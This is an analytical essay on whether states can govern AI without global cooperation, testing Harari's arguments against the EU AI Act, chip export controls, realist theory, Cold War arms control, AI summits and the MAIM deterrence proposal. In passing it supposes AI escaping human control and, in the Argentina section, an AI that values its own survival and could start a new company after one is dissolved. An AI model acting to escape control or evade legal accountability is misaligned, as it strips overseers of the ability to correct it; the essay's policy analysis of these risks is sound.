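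AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so rules about training may well spread beyond Europe. Rules about features spread less easily because a company can withhold a feature from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with AI models that handle images. A company can also keep its strongest model in its own laboratory, and the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market.

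The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, including one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine those companies began a year later. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control over AI. The EU has therefore given American labs legal duties about one of the dangers Harari fears most, without needing the agreement of the United States or China.

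Two things weaken this as evidence against Harari. The EU is 27 countries that pooled their markets and some of their lawmaking, the sort of cooperation he recommends. I doubt Belgium alone could have done it. The EU has also begun to retreat. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It presented the change partly as a way to make Europe more competitive. The delay would fall well short of the collapse in step 4, but the competitive pressure behind it is the kind Harari describes.

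### Chips and algorithms

Since October 2022, the United States has used a different kind of power by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Unlike a ban on killer robots, which would hold back the country that passed it, these controls hold back a rival. If they work, a state can influence the AI race without anyone's consent.

The United States still needs some help to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines, and American export controls became much tighter in 2023 after both governments adopted their own. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

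Chip controls may also make China less willing to slow down, while making the United States more willing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the controls gave the United States a 90 percent chance of winning when both countries behave alike, it would match a Chinese pause however mild it thought a catastrophe would be. China would match an American pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, up from 1.6 times when the two countries were level.

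How well chip controls work depends on how much AI developers need advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and coding, even though DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. More efficient algorithms made up for much of the difference. Chip controls don't stop algorithms from spreading through papers and engineers' knowledge. Efficient algorithms also weaken laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26 operations, so it would miss models trained with fewer.

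But labs also need chips to find better algorithms, because they test new ideas by training models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. I suspect export controls do more to slow a rival's discoveries than to stop it from copying other people's. One country can use them to delay another's AI development, but not to block it permanently.

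Since 2020, China's own export controls have covered personalised recommendation technology, the kind that chooses what a TikTok user sees next, so a company needs permission to transfer it abroad. But the easiest ways for foreigners to get Chinese AI remain open, because they can use it online and Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download.

Neither country's export controls slow its own AI laboratories. Both governments are using national power over AI largely to protect an advantage, much as one would expect if Harari is right. This shows that neither has chosen to restrain itself unilaterally, but it doesn't show that they can't.

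### Harms that a state can regulate at home

The arms-race argument applies only where a state would lose something to its rivals by restraining itself. For many of the harms Harari worries about, restraint wouldn't have that effect.

Bots that pose as people are the clearest case of an AI problem that a country can act on alone. In 2023, Harari proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create such bots and let them operate unchecked (Fortune, 2023). He feared that if people couldn't tell who was human, trust would collapse and free societies would collapse with it, though dictatorships might survive. A country loses no military advantage by protecting its own citizens from these bots. California passed a law in 2018 against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes. Bots run from abroad are harder to catch, but a government can act against the platforms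 that carry them.

A national court can likewise hold a company liable for the harm its AI does, including a foreign company that has customers or property in the country. Domestic surveillance is different, because the government that could stop it is often the one doing it. A democracy can limit its own police without a treaty, and a treaty would probably do little for the North Koreans Harari imagines wearing surveillance bracelets.

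Other harms do cross borders. Strict laws in Denmark would not protect Danes from another country's autonomous weapons, from hackers abroad who use AI, or from an AI that escaped control in California. The premise is much more convincing for these dangers, which include the one that now worries Harari most.

### The ban on AI personhood

A single parliament could nonetheless pass Harari's main legal proposal of 2026, a ban on legal personhood for AI, which he discussed with Klein in May. A legal person can own property, hold a bank account and run a business. Corporations already have this status, but humans make their decisions. Harari fears companies with no humans in them, which could hire people, invest, and give money to politicians in return for more rights for AIs. The ban would not stop anyone developing AI. Harari expects it to be popular, and thinks companies would struggle to explain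 in public why they opposed it.

The newsletter Future of Citizenship describes Harari as calling for a global ban on recognising AIs as persons, and mentions that some US states have already moved to pass their own bans. Harari told Klein that it would be extremely dangerous for "any country" to grant this recognition. He wants every country to adopt the rule, but each can do so without waiting for the rest.

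Harari worries about the country that doesn't regulate AI. He suggested that Qatar, which has plenty of money and energy but few citizens, might welcome millions of AI companies that paid taxes there and traded all over the world. At Davos in January 2026, according to The Christian Post, he imagined the United States doing the same in the name of deregulation. This race for business looks more like the competition between tax havens than an arms race.

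Argentina has come closest to trying it. In June 2026 President Javier Milei defended a plan for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, and Harari replied in the same newspaper. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarises the exchange. Harari objected that a court can jail a human executive but not an AI. Milei answered that courts already punish corporations by fining them, seizing their assets or dissolving them, and that this could deter an AI that "values its own survival". He added that AI-run businesses may appear anyway, and that legal status would bring them under the law. His deterrence argument seems weak to me, because an AI need not care whether its company survives, and if a court dissolved one company, the AI might simply start another.

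The bill is also more cautious than Milei's description of it. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for some acts and, when it is founded, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. A Senate committee took the bill up again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), but it was still a bill in late September (ABC Color, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*).

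Harari asks what other countries could do about the Qatari companies. As a partial answer, they could refuse to recognise the companies, bar their own banks from serving them, and require every company that trades in their territory to name a human who is answerable for it. The EU or the United States could probably enforce these measures because their markets are so large. A small country that needs foreign investment would find it harder, and an AI company could always hire someone to be the named human.

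## The realist objection and the problem of trust

A government can fine a foreign company or bar it from the market, but no court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. Realism, the school of thought that explains states' actions by their pursuit of security and power, starts from this lack of enforcement. The realist objection to Harari is that even a danger that threatens every country may not give rivals a strong enough shared interest to hold them to an agreement.

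### Why rivals might race anyway

Kenneth Waltz gave realism its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states live in anarchy, meaning that nobody rules over them, not that they are always fighting. A state has no police to call, so it has to protect itself and won't put the common good ahead of its own survival. Waltz expected this of democracies and dictatorships alike. On this view, a pledge to stop short of superintelligence lasts only as long as each government wants to keep it.

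Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article how the security dilemma can lead two states that want only safety into an arms race. Whatever one builds to defend itself looks like a threat to the other, which builds something in return. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may well meet the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can fix them, can also find flaws in a rival's. But much of the article is about what makes the dilemma milder, and Jervis thought cooperation was quite possible when states could see what the other side was building.

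Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also care about relative gains, or who gains more. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much it minds falling behind. Suppose an AI treaty would give the United States a payoff of 3 and China a payoff of 4, while each gets 2 without it. The treaty's value to the United States is then 3 − *k*. If *k* is more than 1, that value is below 2, and the United States refuses a deal that would have made it better off in absolute terms. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

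Now suppose both governments expect a catastrophe without the treaty, so having no treaty is worth −5 to each. The United States then signs unless *k* is more than 8. Concern about relative gains is therefore a serious obstacle to Harari's global safety net for workers, but a smaller one to an agreement that prevents a disaster both sides expect.

John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that no state can be sure what another will want in twenty years, so the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. He thought oceans would stop any country from dominating the whole world unless it gained clear nuclear superiority. Superintelligence might offer another way to dominate, which would make great powers less willing to give it up than anything else. But his theory assumes that a state controls the power it acquires. If Harari is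 right that AI is an agent that could escape control, the state that wins the race might not gain any power.

Realists can point to the Covid pandemic as a common danger that did not unite countries. A review in the magazine Compact of a new defence of realism by the British scholar Patrick Porter mentions the international scramble for ventilators and vaccines. COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered roughly half of that. On the other hand, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Neither lost anything to the other by doing so, which is not true of a pause in AI.

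### Harari's replies

Waltz, Jervis, Grieco and Mearsheimer did not direct these arguments at Harari, so applying them to him is an inference. The critics who do name him tend not to be realists. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of *Nexus* in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that he extrapolates from bad news and assumes that nobody will develop countermeasures. That isn't a realist argument, but it would strengthen the realist case if it were right, because rivals would have less of a common disaster to fear.

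Harari answers the realists in chapter 11 of *Nexus*, part of which appears in Zen Book Club's *The Silicon Curtain*. He writes in the chapter that "AI, too, is a global problem", and attributes the danger to human disunity rather than malevolent computers. Near the end, he likens the outlook of Mearsheimer and Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "veneer theory", the belief that civilisation only thinly covers a savage nature. Harari replies that states are themselves the product of long efforts to build trust, and that people who cared only for power could never have created them.

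He said much the same in May 2026, when Klein played him a clip of Stephen Miller, Donald Trump's deputy chief of staff, saying that the world "is governed by force". Harari replied that if that were the whole truth, people "would still be living in tiny hunter-gatherer bands".

This answers Miller well but doesn't really answer Waltz, who never denied that people cooperate inside states, where a government can punish cheats. Modern realism also doesn't need a dark view of human nature. *In defence of darkness*, Marcus Colla's review of Porter's book, explains that Porter thinks states would have to prepare for rivalry even if everybody wanted to cooperate. Colla is unconvinced by Porter's history, and describes the position as a sort of Pascal's wager, in which wrongly trusting others is too dangerous. Many officials probably think about AI this way.

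Morgenthau did rest his theory on human nature, so Harari's charge fits him better. Yet *Roundtable 13-7* (Craig, Drieschova and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of an earlier book by Porter, points out that Morgenthau eventually decided that nuclear weapons had made the system of separate states untenable and that the world needed a single government. So a famous realist went further than Harari does in response to a shared danger.

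Miller's version has another weakness. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a historian's blog, points out that urging states to pursue power is pointless if they always do so anyway. If they need urging, they must have some choice.

Harari's second reply to Miller is that leaders constantly misjudge their own strength. A world in which the weak give way to the strong is peaceful only if everybody agrees on who is strong. The Americans thought they were stronger in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin expected to crush Ukraine in 48 hours. This point may apply even better to AI, since a government can use satellites to count a rival's tanks but not its algorithms. It also creates a difficulty for Harari, because leaders who misjudge their own armies can just as easily misjudge whether a rival is keeping a treaty.

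Harari accepts that countries have some need for military force. When Klein raised Israel's need for force, Harari agreed that it was real "to some extent" and said that having both a strong army and a peace agreement was better than having either alone. In *How to prevent a new age of imperialism?*, written before a 2024 summit on Ukraine, he says that countries "naturally seek safety in armaments and military alliances" once international rules become meaningless. Realists would agree, and add that the rules never meant much when a great power's survival was at stake.

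### What kept the peace

Harari's main evidence that states can change is the decline of war since 1945. In a 2022 Economist essay on the stakes in Ukraine, written shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, he said that foreign conquest had not wiped any internationally recognised country off the map since 1945. (South Vietnam, which dozens of governments recognised, is an exception.) He again cited the small military share of modern budgets, this time putting it at about 6.5 percent. In *Nexus* he contrasts the modern share with that of China's Song dynasty, which spent 83 percent of its budget on the military in 1065.

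Data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute support Harari's modern figure, putting the military's average share of government spending at 7.1 percent in 2024. His 10 percent for health is also about right for the average country. But his comparison with the past exaggerates the change, because the rest of the budget has grown enormously. The great powers spent roughly 3 to 5 percent of national income on their forces in the years before the First World War, and the United States spends more than 3 percent now. World military spending also rose by 9.4 percent in 2024 after inflation, the steepest rise since at least the end of the Cold War.

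Even if the peace is real, Harari's explanation for it supports much of the realist case, because the first of his three causes is deterrence. He argues that nuclear weapons turned war between superpowers into "collective suicide". His other two causes are that wealth came to depend on knowledge, which armies cannot seize, and that leaders came to see war as evil and avoidable.

Realists would also point to American power. Porter's earlier book, *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020), argues that the rules-based order always rested on coercion by the United States, though the reviewers in the roundtable disagree about how far that is true. Harari's favourite counterexample is Qatar, a tiny country with vast gas reserves and only about 300,000 citizens. If the world is a jungle, he writes in *Nexus*, it is one "in which tigers allow fat chickens to live in relative safety". But Qatar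 hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and in October 2025 Trump promised to treat an attack on it as a threat to the United States. Kuwait had no such promise when Iraq annexed it in 1990, and an American-led army had to reverse the annexation.

Harari's example of Brazil is stronger. He says Brazil could conquer Uruguay but has no wish to, and realists have trouble explaining why so many neighbours have stopped fearing each other. Unfortunately, the United States and China still fear each other, and their relationship matters most for AI.

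### Trusting like the French and the Germans

In his 2018 Economist essay, Harari wrote that only greater trust between countries can prevent an AI arms race. He gave the example of France and Germany. If the Germans promised that they had no secret laboratory for killer robots under the Bavarian Alps, the French would probably believe them, despite the three wars the two countries fought in seventy years. Harari said Americans and Chinese need to build the same level of trust.

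The French did not trust the Germans at first. Germany had lost a war and was under occupation. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil, and its allies set up an agency to inspect its arms industry. France and West Germany had already put their coal and steel under a common authority, and American troops stayed in West Germany to protect both countries from the Soviet Union. Trust grew over several decades with these arrangements in place. China and the United States have no common protector, neither has defeated the other, and by Harari's own estimate AI may surpass humans within ten years.

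In a March 2025 talk in Beijing called *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, Harari said he asks the people leading AI development why they move so fast when they admit the dangers. Almost all answer that they would rather be careful but can't trust their competitors to slow down too. He then asks whether they think they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and the same people say yes. Harari finds this absurd, because people have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI.

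A developer could reply that her position is consistent, because she can train and test her own system but not her competitors. She might distrust both her competitors and her own AI, but think her AI slightly less likely to cause a disaster than theirs. Harari answers that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so its original design doesn't guarantee how it will behave later. This shows that developers have a double standard, demanding proof of good faith from people and accepting much less from machines, but it doesn't show that the competitors are trustworthy. If nobody can trust superintelligence, it is sensible to avoid building it until somebody can, and to find a way to check that others aren't building it either.

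Harari also said that "together, humans can control AI". Cooperation would give researchers more time, but two friendly governments could still fail at a technical problem that neither knows how to solve.

His best example of an agreement under strain suggests that trust may not be needed. He told Klein that Egypt's peace with Israel held after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and that fear of Israel's army was only half the explanation, since the same army had not deterred Hamas. But the other half need not be trust, because the 1979 treaty limits the forces each side may keep near the border, an international force checks that they comply, and the United States has paid both countries generously. Relations have been cold for most of the time since the treaty.

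### What Cold War enemies agreed to

The most ambitious attempt to control a dangerous technology failed within months. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls discussed afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

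Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, much as Waltz would expect. An AI treaty could face the same problem. The leading country would want inspections before it slowed down, and the trailing country might see those inspections as a way to keep it behind.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the Baruch Plan with interwar plans for an international air force. Both failed, but more modest oversight of nuclear energy and civil aviation followed. SuperSummary's study guide to Morgenthau draws a similar distinction between disarmament, which tries to end an arms race by removing weapons, and arms control, which only regulates their types or numbers.

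The Cold War powers had more success with the second. Their agreements tended to follow what each could check:

- The test ban of 1963 covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them.
- The 1972 limits on missiles relied on spy satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct.
- The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors into each other's bases and stationed some outside a missile factory in each country. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.
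- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". The record suggests that verification mattered more than trust, at least between governments that each had something to gain from the deal. This counts against Harari's claim that only trust can stop an arms race, and against the idea that rivals cannot bind themselves at all.

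But the United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Jamie Metzl, in *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, judges that nuclear controls have been "far better than nothing" but have "also significantly failed".

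AI is harder to check than missiles in some ways. Anyone can copy a model in minutes, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips, and the developer would have to hand over a training record that accounted for the snapshots. The scheme depends on knowing where the chips are, and better algorithms weaken it just as they weaken laws based on computing power.

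### What states have agreed on AI

Governments have signed a good many statements about AI. The main ones show how readily they join when little is at stake:

| Date | Occasion | Result | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, Britain | 28 countries and the EU recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm | None among the leading AI powers |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | China |
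| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Other nuclear powers |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 signatories backed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | United States and Britain |
| February 2026 | Summit on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 countries endorsed principles for responsible use | United States and China |
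| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration | None among the leading AI powers |

None of these limits how powerful an AI anyone may build, and the meetings also drifted away from safety. By the Paris meeting, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*, the series "at times resembled" a trade fair. At New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

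The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is a binding treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. China did not, and the convention leaves out national security, where the arms race is taking place.

The United Nations has included more countries but asked less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, but neither can make rules. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could still be useful if it persuaded governments that they face the same danger.

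American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed to a sentence on nuclear weapons, but it required little of them because neither was planning to let a computer launch its missiles. The agreement has some value as a precedent, but it included no inspections and did not address the race for more capable systems. The record so far fits the realists' view better than Harari's, although the Cold War powers took 17 years to get from Baruch's proposal to their first treaty limiting nuclear tests.

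### Deterrence instead of trust

Rival countries could restrain each other without agreeing on anything, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, possibly with missiles. Knowing this, no country would try to build one.

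Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. The plan is realist in spirit because each state has only to prevent a rival from becoming too strong. A country that fell behind would also have some leverage under the plan, which it might not have under a treaty drafted by the leading country.

*Against racing to AGI* describes deterrence as promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But it warns that the threats could lead to war, and says they would probably only delay the most advanced AI. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

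The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Under nuclear deterrence, countries threaten to retaliate for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas under MAIM a country must recognise a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory before it is complete and strike on that judgement. Harari's point about miscalculation is strongest here, because a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to succeed might start a war over an ordinary training run. A government that noticed too late would have failed to deter its rival. To make the threat safe, each side would need reliable knowledge of what the other was building, which it would also need to verify a treaty.
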